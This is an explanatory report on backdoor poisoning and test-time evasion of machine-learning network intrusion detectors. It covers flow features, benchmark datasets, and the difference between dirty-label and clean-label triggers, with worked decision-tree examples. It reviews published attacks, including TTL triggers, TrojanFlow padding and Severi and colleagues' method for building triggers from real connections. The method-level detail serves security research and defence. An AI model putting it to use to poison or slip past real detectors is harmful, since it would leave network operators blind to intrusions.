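# Backdoor poisoning and test-time evasion of machine-learning intrusion detectors

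## What does a learning intrusion detector learn from, and where can it be attacked?

A network intrusion detector is a program that monitors the traffic on a computer network and labels it as benign or as an attack. Older detectors compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns analysts have written for known attacks. A learning detector derives its own rule from examples of past traffic. Companies increasingly rely on learning detectors because the volume of data is large and warnings have to come quickly, according to *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023). An attacker who tampers with the examples before the detector learns from them may be able to choose what it will later miss, which is called poisoning. An attacker who cannot reach the examples can instead alter the attack traffic until the finished detector labels it benign, which is called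 evasion.

### From packets to a label

Many learning detectors don't use packet contents and work on flows instead. A flow is a record that summarises one connection between two machines with numbers such as its duration and the number of bytes transferred. Zeek, a widely used network monitoring tool, writes these records to a file named conn.log, one per connection.

The manual page on Zeek's *conn.log* includes a record of a request for a web page. A machine on the local network connected from its port 46378 to port 80, the usual port for web traffic, on an outside server. Zeek reduced the ten packets of the connection, from opening handshake to orderly close, to one line. That line gives a duration of 0.254 seconds, six packets out and four back, 77 bytes of content out and 295 back, and the connection state SF, meaning the connection opened and closed normally. It omits the text of the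 web request. Zeek defines thirteen connection states, including S0 for an attempt that got no reply and REJ for one that the other side rejected. A machine that probes many closed ports tends to produce many records of both kinds.

The model's input is a fixed-length row of numbers, called features. Some detectors use one row per flow, while others combine several connections into a row. Severi and colleagues group the connections that involve one internal machine and one destination port within a 30-second window. For each group, they count the connections by protocol and by state, and compute the sum, minimum and maximum of packets, bytes and duration. If a machine makes three web connections in a window, all with state SF, and sends 6, 8 and 10 packets, the row contains a sum of 24, a minimum of 6, a maximum of 10 and a count of 3 for state SF. The model receives only these summary values,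 not the individual connection records.

The model computes a score from this row, say 0.08 on a scale where 1 means attack, and a threshold of perhaps 0.5 turns the score into the label "benign". The model got its scoring rule in training, when an algorithm adjusted the model's internal numbers to bring its scores for many labeled rows close to their labels. No field in Zeek's connection record shows whether the connection was an attack, so the training labels have to come from another source.

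### Where the training traffic and its labels come from

The labelling a detector needs depends on its type. A classifier trains on labelled examples of benign and attack traffic and learns to tell them apart. An anomaly detector trains on normal traffic and flags whatever departs from it. A common design for anomaly detectors is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. After training on normal flows, it reproduces similar flows well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector raises an alarm when the error is large.

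An anomaly detector doesn't need labelled attacks, but its builders have to assume that the training traffic is nearly clean. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) mentions an autoencoder-based detector whose designers assumed that malicious poisoning made up less than 2% of the data. If an attacker can slip enough odd traffic into the training data, the detector will later treat that traffic as normal, even though the attacker hasn't touched any labels. Against a classifier, the attacker can try to manipulate both the traffic and the labels.

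In research, the training traffic and its labels usually come from a test bed. Researchers build a small network, launch known attacks on it and label the recordings accordingly. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) point out that a model trained on such data may learn accidents of the test bed instead of properties of the attacks. For example, their own models' classifications depended on the average time-to-live of incoming packets. Time-to-live, or TTL, is a counter in the packet header that stops packets from circulating forever. Its average makes little sense as a sign of an attack, but it happened to differ between the attack traffic and the rest in both datasets they used.

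Four datasets recur in this literature:

- NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of the data from a 1999 competition, which go back to simulated military network traffic from 1998.
- CTU-13 consists of thirteen recordings that the Czech Technical University in Prague made in 2011. They mix normal traffic with traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked machines under a common operator.
- CIC-IDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, holds more than 2.3 million flows, by the count of Bachl and colleagues, with denial-of-service, infiltration, brute-force, web and scanning attacks among them.
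- CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is its larger successor. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, describe it as a widely used benchmark with over 80 features.

Outside the laboratory, operators have no schedule of attacks, so they have to infer the labels for their traffic. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) lists the methods of its time for collecting suspicious traffic. One was the honeynet, a set of decoy machines whose incoming traffic is all treated as suspect. Another was to watch for machines that scan unused addresses and distrust whatever they sent next. A third used an existing anomaly detector to sort the traffic. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) explains that accurate labellers are too slow or resource-intensive to run on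 all traffic, while those that need less computation mislabel both innocuous and suspicious traffic. For instance, a worm that carries a list of targets has no need to scan, so a scan-based labeller would classify its traffic as innocuous.

These methods also let outsiders add to the training set. Anyone can send packets to a decoy machine, and if the operator trains on what the decoy collects, the sender has supplied some of the training examples without breaking into anything.

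### Tampering before training and after it

The standard vocabulary for these attacks comes from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks against AI agents. The draft is open for comment until December 18, and the 2025 edition is still the current final version.

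Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which they happen. Evasion happens at the deployment stage, after training, when the attacker modifies test samples so that the model misclassifies them. Evasion of an intrusion detector succeeds when the detector labels attack traffic as benign, and the escape rate is the share of attack samples labelled this way. An attacker may tailor the change to each sample or look for a universal perturbation, a single change that causes misclassification when added to many different samples.

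Data poisoning attacks the training stage. The attacker inserts or modifies training examples, and the percentage of examples affected is the poisoning rate. In the simplest form, label flipping, the attacker falsifies labels without changing the traffic. This tends to make the detector worse overall, so an operator who tracks accuracy will often notice.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model associates a trigger, such as unusual packet timing or a set of extra connections, with the label the attacker wants, but classifies other traffic as usual. Ariffin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, compare label flipping with backdoor poisoning on CIC-IDS2017. They judge label flipping by how far overall performance falls. For the backdoor, they count how many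 flows with the trigger pass as benign and check that accuracy on clean traffic hasn't changed, since a visible drop would reveal the attack.

A backdoor attacker must plant a trigger before the detector is trained and later send attack traffic that carries it. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires control of both training and testing data. Evasion, for example, requires control of only the test traffic. Any advantage in escape rate that a backdoor may bring has to be weighed against the extra access it requires.

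Backdoors differ in what they demand of the labels. In dirty-label poisoning the attacker falsifies some of them. The experiments in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) are of this kind: the trigger went into 1% of the data, half of it malicious traffic and half benign, and the malicious half received the label "benign". In clean-label poisoning every planted example keeps its correct label. The attacker might put the trigger into harmless traffic, which the operator then correctly labels as benign, and rely on the model to connect the two. Vassilev and colleagues regard the clean-label setting as more realistic, because labelling often happens out of the attacker's reach, but they add that it typically takes more poisoned samples. (They write of "regular" poisoning where many papers say dirty-label.)

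The table sets out what the attacker touches in each case.

| Attack | Training traffic | Training labels | Traffic sent to the finished detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Untouched | Untouched | Altered |
| Label flipping | Untouched | Falsified | Untouched |
| Dirty-label backdoor | Trigger added | Some falsified | Trigger added |
| Clean-label backdoor | Trigger added | All correct | Trigger added |

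A backdoor trigger and a universal perturbation can look alike, since both are fixed patterns that let many attack samples pass. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) compares adversarial inputs used for evasion to bugs in an honestly trained model, whereas a backdoor is a flaw that somebody put there. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs to test the pattern on a clean model, which is the same detector trained without the poisoned data. If the pattern gets just as much attack traffic past the clean model, the poisoning did not make it more effective.

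### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can send

Attackers differ in how much they know about the detector as well as in what data they control. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the design of the model. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to submit traffic and see how the detector classifies it. Vassilev and colleagues place a range of gray-box cases in between. An important one here is the attacker who does not have the model but knows which features it uses and holds similar data. Such an attacker can train a surrogate model, develop the attack on it and hope that the attack transfers to the victim's detector. A poisoner can also be a black-box attacker. The adversary in Severi and colleagues' study can place examples in the training set and query the classifier but cannot inspect its weights.

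An attacker who knows everything about a model may still fail to attack it on a network, because the attacker controls packets and connections (the problem space), while the model receives rows of numbers computed from them (the feature space). Image classifiers have little or no such gap, since changing a pixel directly changes the model's input. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) describes the extraction of features from packets as a level of indirection that traditional backdoor studies lack. *Active Paths* makes the same point about flow records, arguing that an attack that edits the record itself is unrealistic because the record only aggregates what the packets contained.

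The earlier window of three connections shows how the gap constrains an attacker. Severi and colleagues allow their adversary to insert traffic but not to modify or remove any. If this adversary adds a connection with 40 packets, the sum rises from 24 to 64 and the maximum from 10 to 40, but the minimum stays at 6 because adding a connection can't raise it. If the model would accept the row as benign with a minimum of 20, changing the minimum to 20 would work in feature space, but this adversary could not produce traffic to match. A study that edits feature rows freely may therefore report attacks that nobody could carry out.

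### From worm signatures to triggers in traffic

Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues targeted Polygraph, a network security system that generated worm signatures from byte patterns in suspicious flows. Their worm accompanied each infection attempt with a fake flow that resembled it but lacked the bytes essential to the exploit. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope with 80% noise in its suspicious traffic, but 50% deliberate noise was enough to prevent reliable signatures. Newsome and colleagues showed in the same year that poisoning did not require wrong labels. A worm could add irrelevant features to its own, correctly labelled samples, and Polygraph would build them into a signature that later copies of the worm did not match. They estimated that a worm Polygraph could otherwise have stopped at 0.5% of vulnerable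 machines would reach 33%. Both attacks corrupted the learned rule but gave the attacker no secret signal to use later. BadNets introduced such a signal in 2017. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of street signs to misread a stop sign bearing a yellow sticky note, while its accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. Bachl and colleagues applied the method to network flows two years later. Their trigger was a slight change to the TTL of a flow's first packet, which an attacker can produce with real packets and which is rare in benign traffic. On two datasets the backdoor worked at least 99.8% of the time, and the detectors' overall accuracy was still 98.9% or higher.

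## How does a planted trigger change what the detector learns?

Training fits a model to every row of data, regardless of who supplied it. A backdoor attacker supplies rows that contain a trigger and are labeled benign, and the easiest way to fit those rows is to learn the rule that anything containing the trigger is benign.

### The attack in symbols

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines the attack formally. Its definitions are meant for image classifiers but fit flow records just as well.

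The clean training set B consists of pairs (x, y), where x is the row of features for one flow and y is its label, 0 for benign and 1 for attack. The attacker chooses a function T that inserts the trigger. In the simplest case, T overwrites only a few features with fixed values. Applying T to some rows gives the poisoned set P of pairs (T(x), ỹ), where ỹ is the row's label in P. In a dirty-label attack, x is an attack flow and the attacker falsely sets ỹ to 0. In a clean-label attack, x is a benign flow, so ỹ = 0 is correct.

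The operator trains on B and P together. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output for a row moves away from that row's label. Training searches for the model f with the smallest value of

Σ L(f(x), y) over B + Σ L(f(T(x)), ỹ) over P.

Only the attacker could write this as two sums, because the operator has a single list of rows. The poisoning rate is α = |P| / (|B| + |P|), where the bars denote the number of rows. Some papers, including *CatBack* (2025) on backdoors in tabular data, divide by the number of clean rows alone. The choice hardly matters at low rates, but 25,000 poisoned rows added to 100,000 clean ones give a rate of 20% by the first definition and 25% by the second.

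Write f_B for the clean model, trained on B alone, and f_P for the model trained on both sets. The attacker has two goals:

1. For as many attack flows x as possible, f_P(T(x)) = 0, so the triggered attack passes as benign.
2. On flows without the trigger, f_P is about as accurate as f_B.

### A hundred poisoned flows among 100,000

Suppose a training set holds 100,000 flows, of which 90,000 are benign and 10,000 are attacks. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The attacker picks 100 attack flows at random, puts the trigger in them and changes their labels to benign. The total is still 100,000, so the poisoning rate is 0.1%. The set now has 90,100 benign labels and 9,900 attack labels.

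The operator trains a decision tree, a model that classifies a row through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. At each split, the training algorithm tries many questions and keeps the one that produces the purest groups. A common measure is Gini impurity. If a share p of a group's rows is labeled "attack", the impurity is G = 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when all rows have the same label and 0.5 when the group is evenly mixed. The gain from a question is the impurity before the split minus the average impurity, weighted by group size, after it.

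At the top of the tree, p is 0.099, so G is about 0.178. Assume that one ordinary feature, say packets per second, separates real attacks from benign traffic perfectly. A question about it puts the 90,000 benign flows in one group and all 10,000 real attacks, including the 100 with false labels, in the other. The benign group has an impurity of 0. In the attack group, p is 0.99 and G is 0.0198. This group holds a tenth of the flows, so the average impurity is 0.00198 and the gain is about 0.176. A question about the trigger would gain only 0.00002, because it would separate 100 flows and leave the other 99,900 about as mixed as before. The tree therefore starts with packets per second, as it would without the attack.

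In the attack group, 9,900 flows have the label "attack" and 100 have the label "benign". The attacker chose those 100 flows at random, so neither packets per second nor any other ordinary feature can separate them from the rest, except by chance. Splitting on the trigger separates the two sets completely and reduces the impurity from 0.0198 to 0. The finished tree labels a flow with a high packet rate as an attack unless it carries the trigger.

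This result holds only if the tree allows leaves (its final groups) as small as 100 flows, and many operators set a minimum leaf size to stop a tree from memorising oddities. The trigger must also be rare among attacks. If 500 of the untouched attack flows had the same feature value, the leaf would contain 500 attack labels and 100 benign ones, and the tree would label it "attack". *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) explains this in terms of density. The poisoned examples can shift the model's boundary if there are enough of them, few clean examples lie nearby, or the model's confidence in that region is low.

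False labels have a similar effect on a neural network, although it doesn't use yes-or-no questions. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for two classes, each row pushes on the model's raw score in proportion to the difference between output and label. Suppose the network outputs 0.98 for one of the poisoned attack flows because of its packet rate. The label is 0, so the push is 0.98, close to the maximum. The 9,900 correctly labelled attacks counteract any change in how the network treats packet rates, but not a change in how it treats the trigger, because none of them has it.

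### Why correct labels make a trigger hard to learn

Suppose the attacker cannot falsify labels and puts the same trigger into 100 randomly chosen benign flows. The decision tree's split on packets per second puts them all in the benign group with the other 89,900. That group is already pure, so no further split can improve it, and the tree never uses the trigger. Later attack traffic carrying the trigger still lands in the attack group because of its packet rate, and the detector catches it. A neural network that already gives these benign flows a score of 0.02 has an error of only 0.02 to correct on each, about a fiftieth of the error from a false label.

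In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the BadNets attack but added the trigger only to images that already belonged to the target class. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class. By their account, a model relies little on the trigger when it can classify an image by its ordinary content. *Checkerboard* (2026) likewise describes a clean-label trigger as competing with the target class's own features. To make the attack more effective, Turner and his co-authors slightly distorted each image before adding the trigger, so that it was hard for a model to classify but still looked correctly labelled to a person.

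A network flow contains no image to distort, but the attacker can choose which benign flows to poison. Suppose 100 benign flows are nightly backups with packet rates as high as the attacks'. The question about packets per second puts them in the attack group, which then holds 100 flows labeled benign and 10,000 labeled attack. If the backups carry the trigger, a question about the trigger again splits this group into two pure groups, one labeled benign and the other labeled attack.

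| What the attacker poisons | Labels in the high-packet-rate group | Impurity before asking about the trigger | Impurity after | Later attacks with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random attack flows, relabelled benign | 9,900 attack, 100 benign | 0.0198 | 0 | Pass |
| 100 random benign flows, labels correct | 10,000 attack | 0 | 0 | Caught |
| 100 attack-like benign flows, labels correct | 10,000 attack, 100 benign | 0.0196 | 0 | Pass |

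The choice of trigger can have the same effect. If the trigger includes a high packet rate, inserting it moves an ordinary benign flow into the attack group, where its correct label is an exception that the tree has to fit. The tree can then separate the flow using the rest of the trigger, perhaps a combination of duration and size that attacks rarely show. A trigger made only of features the model ignores would leave the flow in its original group. Clean-label attackers therefore usually look for features that strongly influence the model's decisions, as Severi and colleagues did for network flows.

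The clearest test of how much the choice of carriers matters comes from malware detection. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) trained boosted decision trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small trees, to recognise malicious Windows programs. They poisoned 1% of the training rows with a trigger of influential features and left all labels correct. On the newer of their two datasets, a trigger made of rare values got about 16% of malware past the model when the carriers were random benign programs, and 99% when they were benign programs that resembled malware. Accuracy on clean files was close to 99% in both cases. The gap was smaller on the older dataset, at 78% against 98%, so random carriers can be enough when the trigger is influential. Utomo and colleagues changed feature rows and did not build working programs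 containing the trigger.

Other evidence suggests that clean-label attacks can be easier than the worked example implies. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) set a single feature to a value 10% beyond its normal range, left the labels correct and did not optimise the trigger. In most of their experiments, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. However, it required more poisoned examples than an attack with false labels. For one network trained on a forest-cover dataset, it took 121 examples with correct labels, compared with 37 with false ones.

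The difference probably has to do with how well the models could do without the trigger. On two of the datasets, physics measurements and loan records, the models were right only 66% to 79% of the time. Many examples of the target class must have been sitting in mixed groups, where a trigger has something to explain. Detectors trained on the common intrusion benchmarks often reach 99%, which leaves much less room. (Pleiter and colleagues themselves explain the cases where the clean-label attack failed by the small number of examples in the target class.)

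Their results also weaken the rule that influential features make the best triggers. The rule held on the physics data and a synthetic dataset, but they found no clear link on the other datasets. On the loan data, some networks learned triggers in less important features more easily. Above a poisoning rate of 3%, almost any feature worked as a trigger.

### Why the usual test misses the backdoor

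An operator normally tests a detector on flows kept out of training. In the worked example, clean test flows don't carry the trigger, so none reaches the leaf the attacker created. The poisoned tree therefore labels each one as a clean tree would.

The check does not improve if the operator sets aside a fifth of the poisoned dataset for testing. About 20 of the 100 poisoned flows end up in the test set with their false labels. The backdoored model classifies them as benign, which matches those labels, so the test counts about 20 successful attacks as correct classifications.

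Overall accuracy can stay high even when every test flow carries the trigger. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* tests this on a dataset in which only about 3% of flows are malicious. The trigger used the time-to-live (TTL) counter, following Bachl and colleagues. The highest TTL in a flow normally lay between 62 and 64, and the trigger set it to 66. The share of malicious flows that the network caught fell from 91% to 5%, while overall accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 97.8%. With a second trigger value for the lowest TTL, the network caught no malicious flows.

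A lower poisoning rate leaves less to notice in the training data. Spelter and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, equivalent to one flow in 100,000.

### Why one trigger works for many attacks

The attacker can reuse one trigger across attack flows. The tree above tests for it in every flow in the attack group, whatever the flow's other features. A larger tree would have several such groups, perhaps one each for floods, port scans and password guessing, and it would have to learn a split on the trigger in each. Poisoning a random sample of attacks makes this likely. If the attacker had poisoned only port scans, the tree might test for the trigger only in the scan group, and a flood with the trigger would still set off an alarm.

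In a neural network, the trigger can act as a roughly constant subtraction from the raw score, the number that the network converts into an output between 0 and 1. Suppose the trigger subtracts 8. An attack flow with a raw score of 4 and an output of 0.98 drops to −4 and an output of 0.02. A more blatant attack with a raw score of 9 drops only to 1, for an output of 0.73, and the detector still catches it. *Active Paths* found a similar pattern when it measured how much each feature contributed to the output. The flows with the trigger formed their own cluster, and the TTL features contributed most to their benign label.

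### Early experiments on feature values

Researchers created the first backdoors in intrusion detectors by altering rows of features, and they controlled the whole training process. In 2019, Bachl and colleagues used CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, a University of New South Wales dataset of more than two million flows. On each dataset, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, and a neural network with five layers of 512 units. They considered the case of a security company that sells a trained detector containing a backdoor.

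The trigger changed the TTL of a flow's first packet, adding one to values below 128 and subtracting one from values above. All packets in a benign flow usually have the same TTL, so the trigger stood out by giving the TTL a small but non-zero standard deviation within the flow. Only 965 flows in CIC-IDS2017, or about one in 2,400, had such a deviation naturally, and only seven did in UNSW-NB15.

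| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without trigger | Attacks caught without trigger | Success of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 99.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Neural network | 98.9% | 82.9% | 99.8% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Random forest | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Neural network | 99.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

Bachl and colleagues give no poisoning rate, so their results cannot show how little poisoned data would have been enough. On UNSW-NB15, the detectors also missed 15% to 17% of attacks that had no trigger, so some of the triggered attacks would have escaped anyway and should not be attributed to the backdoor. On CIC-IDS2017, correcting for such attacks changes the result by less than one percentage point.

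The paper also examined where the backdoor was stored. In the random forests, removing the leaves that clean flows used least eventually disabled the backdoor almost completely on UNSW-NB15, and accuracy on clean traffic was still above 99% with 90% of the leaves gone. This fits the worked example, where the planted rule has its own leaf. On CIC-IDS2017, the backdoor kept about 30% of its effect, which the paper attributes to regular flows with a varying TTL that use some of the same leaves. In the neural networks, most units were involved in both the backdoor and ordinary classification.

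Jang, An and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Importance-Based Backdoor Attack in NSL-KDD*, tried to choose the trigger more systematically. Their main target was AlertNet, a neural network for intrusion detection with five hidden layers, which they compared with three simpler models. They trained a decision tree on NSL-KDD to find the most important features. The top one was "flag", which records a connection's status, much like Zeek's connection state. They encoded it as a number, and in the tree, values below 0.5 indicated normal traffic. They then set the flag to a chosen value in attack rows, relabelled those rows as normal and made them 5% of the training data. For comparison, they also tried two other features: the share of recent connections that went to the same service, and the share that ended in a certain kind of error.

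The table gives the share of triggered test rows labelled as normal by AlertNet and by a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier.

| Trigger | SVM | AlertNet |
|---|---|---|
| Flag set to 0 | 99.5% | 87% |
| Flag set to 0.2 | 97% | 66% |
| Flag set to 0.4 | 99% | 61.4% |
| Flag set to 0.8 | 93% | 61.2% |
| Same-service share set to 0 | 87% | 45% |
| Error share set to 0 | 92% | 10% |

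AlertNet was 80% accurate on clean test data with or without the backdoor that used a flag of 0. The trigger had a large effect on AlertNet but a small one on the SVM, a difference Jang and colleagues attribute to overfitting in the simpler models. They suggest that a flag of 0 worked best because few rows in the data had that value, which is the rarity condition from the worked example.

Jang and colleagues did not run the triggered rows through a clean model, so it is unclear how much of this success came from the poisoning. An attacker would also set the most important feature to a value typical of normal traffic to evade a detector with no backdoor. The flag value of 0.8 is better evidence of the poisoning's effect, because it lies on the attack side of the tree's threshold and still got 61% of the rows past AlertNet.

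The flag is also hard to change in practice. A probe of a closed port ends in a rejected connection, so the attacker cannot give it the status of a completed one. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a real attack would have to manipulate packets. Severi and colleagues and PCAP-Backdoor start from that requirement.

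## Can a trigger be built from traffic an attacker can really send?

Jang and colleagues planted their backdoor by overwriting one number in each poisoned row, which an attacker on a network can't do directly. To lengthen a flow, for example, the attacker has to change the malware so that it pauses between messages, as *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) explains.

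### What a network lets an attacker change

Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues formalised this problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). They sort the constraints on a real attack into four groups: which changes the attacker can make, whether the altered object still works as intended, whether the change survives the defender's preprocessing, and whether the result looks plausible. Meeting all four often alters features the attacker did not mean to change. If x is the original row and δ is the change the attacker wants, the detector receives x + δ + η, where η is these side effects. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites this formalisation to explain why success rates measured in feature space systematically overestimate what real traffic can achieve.

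Flow records create further difficulties for an attacker who can only add connections, as in Severi and colleagues' study. The attacker can't choose fields such as port, packet count and bytes independently, because protocols use particular ports and packets have a minimum and a maximum length. The records also mix numerical fields with categorical ones, such as the connection state.

In Severi and colleagues' detector, a connection to port 22 can also alter the row that summarises connections to port 80. Most features cover a single port, but two cover all the ports a machine used in the 30-second window: the number of outside machines it contacted and the number of destination ports. Severi (2024) adds in *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments* that the attacker has to take time into account when designing the trigger, which isn't necessary when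 each example is a separate malware file.

A trigger based only on packet timing avoids some of these problems. Ariffin and colleagues point out that an attacker can control the timing of packets on a live network without changing their volume, flags or headers.

An attacker can also pad packets. In *TrojanFlow* (2022), Ning, Xin and Wu lengthened packets with dummy bytes that the recipient could strip off. A small neural network computed a different padding pattern for each flow, usually adding zero or one byte per packet. It could only lengthen packets, up to the maximum size the network allows. Two classifiers assigned 99.6% and 99.8% of the padded flows to the class the attacker wanted. With a fixed trigger in the style of BadNets, the rate was only about 12%, partly because the victim could cut a flow into segments and lose the part with the trigger.

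The classifiers in *TrojanFlow* recognised applications such as Netflix and Skype, not attacks. The attacker trains the whole classifier and hands it to the victim. During training, the attacker adds the trigger to 20% of the data from the other classes and relabels it. Severi and colleagues consider this level of access increasingly unrealistic in security, where companies have become wary of models trained by outsiders. In their own work, the attacker controls only some of the traffic.

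### From important features to real connections

Severi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls one or a few machines on the monitored network and has a small set of labelled traffic similar to the victim's training data. The attack is clean-label, so the attacker inserts the trigger connections into windows of benign traffic. The method has five phases.

The attacker first ranks the features by how strongly they influence the detector's decision that traffic is malicious. One method, SHAP, uses game theory to estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. It may require many queries to the victim's detector, and each query costs money or risks discovery. The attacker can instead train a decision tree on their own data and see which features reduce its impurity most. Severi and colleagues tried this with the Gini measure from the worked example above and with entropy,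 which also falls to zero when all labels in a group agree. They kept the top eight features in each case.

In the second phase, the attacker gives each selected feature a target value near the top of its range in malicious traffic. High values suit an attacker who can only add connections.

No real window may have all these values at once. The third phase therefore searches the attacker's malicious windows for the one closest to the targets. If S is the set of selected features, a_j the target for feature j and x_j its value in a candidate window, the attacker minimises

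√( Σ (x_j − a_j)² ), summed over the features j in S.

Severi and colleagues call the closest window the prototype. In the fourth phase, the attacker searches the connection log for the unbroken run of connections that most closely reproduces the prototype's values, and uses this run as the trigger. Keeping the run unbroken preserves the order of connections that depend on one another. In the fifth phase, the attacker's machine makes the same connections in the same order, amid benign traffic that the operator will later use to train the detector. After training, the attacker adds these connections to malicious traffic.

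Take the earlier window of three web connections with 6, 8 and 10 packets, and suppose the attacker has selected three features: the sum and maximum of packets sent, and the number of rejected connections. The numbers are invented. The best trigger in the log consists of 14 connections to the same port. Eleven were rejected after one packet each, and three completed normally with 57, 30 and 22 packets.

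| Feature | Benign window | Target | Trigger connections | Window with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets sent, sum | 24 | 130 | 120 | 144 |
| Packets sent, maximum | 10 | 60 | 57 | 57 |
| Rejected connections | 0 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Packets sent, minimum | 6 | None | 1 | 1 |
| Normally completed connections | 3 | None | 3 | 6 |

The attacker didn't select the features in the last two rows. They change as a side effect, because rejected connections with one packet inevitably lower the minimum to 1.

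Unlike a trigger that overwrites features with fixed values, these 14 connections produce a row that depends on the window they join. If a window originally has sum s, maximum m and c rejected connections, the new values are s + 120, the larger of m and 57, and c + 11. In a busy window with 2,000 packets, the sum rises by only 6%, which would have little effect on a model. The 11 rejections would still stand out if benign windows rarely contain any. The detector therefore has to learn a pattern that holds across different backgrounds.

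Because the target values come from malicious traffic, a benign window with the trigger looks more like an attack, which makes a clean-label trigger easier to learn. But if the operator's labelling method recognises the copied connections as botnet traffic, it will label the poisoned windows "attack", and the model will learn the opposite of what the attacker wants.

### Smaller and more ordinary triggers

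Some of the connections taken from the log, such as those on other ports, may not affect the selected features. Severi and colleagues' "reduced" trigger leaves these out and keeps the shortest unbroken run of connections that still produces the desired values, so there is less traffic to notice. But the poisoned windows may still look unusual, because the remaining connections come from malicious traffic.

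Their "generated" trigger replaces the fields that don't matter to the backdoor with values typical of benign traffic. The attacker can't draw each field independently, since the result might be a record with six packets and no plausible number of bytes. Severi and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from each field to the fields that depend on it. The probability of a complete record is

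p(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π p(xᵢ | the fields with arrows leading to xᵢ).

They chose the arrows from correlations in the attacker's data and from their own knowledge of network traffic, and left out some that would have made the computation too complex.

Suppose the selected features require a TCP connection to port 80. The program draws a service from such connections in the attacker's data, according to how often each service occurs. It then draws a connection state that fits the service, a source port that fits port 80, and the number of packets sent. If that number is six, it draws a number of reply packets that commonly goes with six. Finally, it draws a byte count for each packet and adds up the counts. The program leaves the values that carry the backdoor unchanged.

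### How often the trigger works

The main experiments used CTU-13's recordings of the Neris botnet. Severi and colleagues trained on two capture periods and tested on 85% of the third. They gave the attacker the remaining 15%, so the attacker's sample came from the same network and botnet as the test traffic. They attacked a gradient-boosted tree model and a feed-forward neural network. For each test, they inserted the trigger into 200 windows that a clean model had classified correctly, and averaged the results over five runs.

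Against gradient boosting, up to 70% of the triggered windows passed as benign at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. At 1%, the success rate reached 95% when the attacker ranked features by entropy. All three kinds of trigger succeeded more than 80% of the time at poisoning rates of 0.5% or more. The triggers succeeded less often against the neural network, with rates of about 70% for the full trigger, about 40% for the reduced one and more than 70% for the generated one.

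Entropy ranked features best on average on this dataset, and SHAP had no general advantage even though it was computed with access to the victim's detector. Triggers built on eight random features worked inconsistently, and results also varied between runs of the same method. Severi and colleagues attribute part of this variation to trigger size, since triggers with more connections tended to succeed more often. The generated triggers were an exception, because they were consistently smaller but no less effective.

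These rates exclude attacks that the clean model had already missed, so they are more informative than a count of all undetected attacks. Severi and colleagues do not report how the clean model classified the same windows with the trigger inserted. A trigger made from malicious-looking values seems unlikely to hide an attack from an unpoisoned model, but only that test could rule it out.

Severi and colleagues measured damage to ordinary performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of attacks caught (recall). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either share is low. On clean data, the F1 scores of the poisoned and clean models differed by less than 0.037 on average. They call the side effects minimal, which is fair for most of their results, but a change of 0.037 could matter to an operator. The clean gradient boosting model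 had an F1 score of 0.959, with precision of 99.6% and recall of 92.5%. If its score fell by 0.037 purely because it missed more attacks, recall would drop to about 86%, and the share of attacks missed would almost double.

The method also worked outside CTU-13. Severi and colleagues tested it on botnet traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and on two tasks that involved distinguishing video traffic from file transfers or chat. They found similar trends, with F1 score changes of 0.002 to 0.046. The chat task had so little data that a poisoning rate of 0.1% would have meant a single poisoned example.

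The attack was much weaker when the detector did not use hand-designed sums and counts. In one experiment, an autoencoder compressed each block of 100 consecutive connections into learned features, which the neural network then classified. Severi and colleagues used a trigger of 50 connections because shorter ones gave poor results.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Change in F1 on clean data |
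|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.002 |
| 1% | 6.6% | 0.003 |
| 2% | 16.6% | 0.005 |
| 4% | 36.2% | 0.009 |
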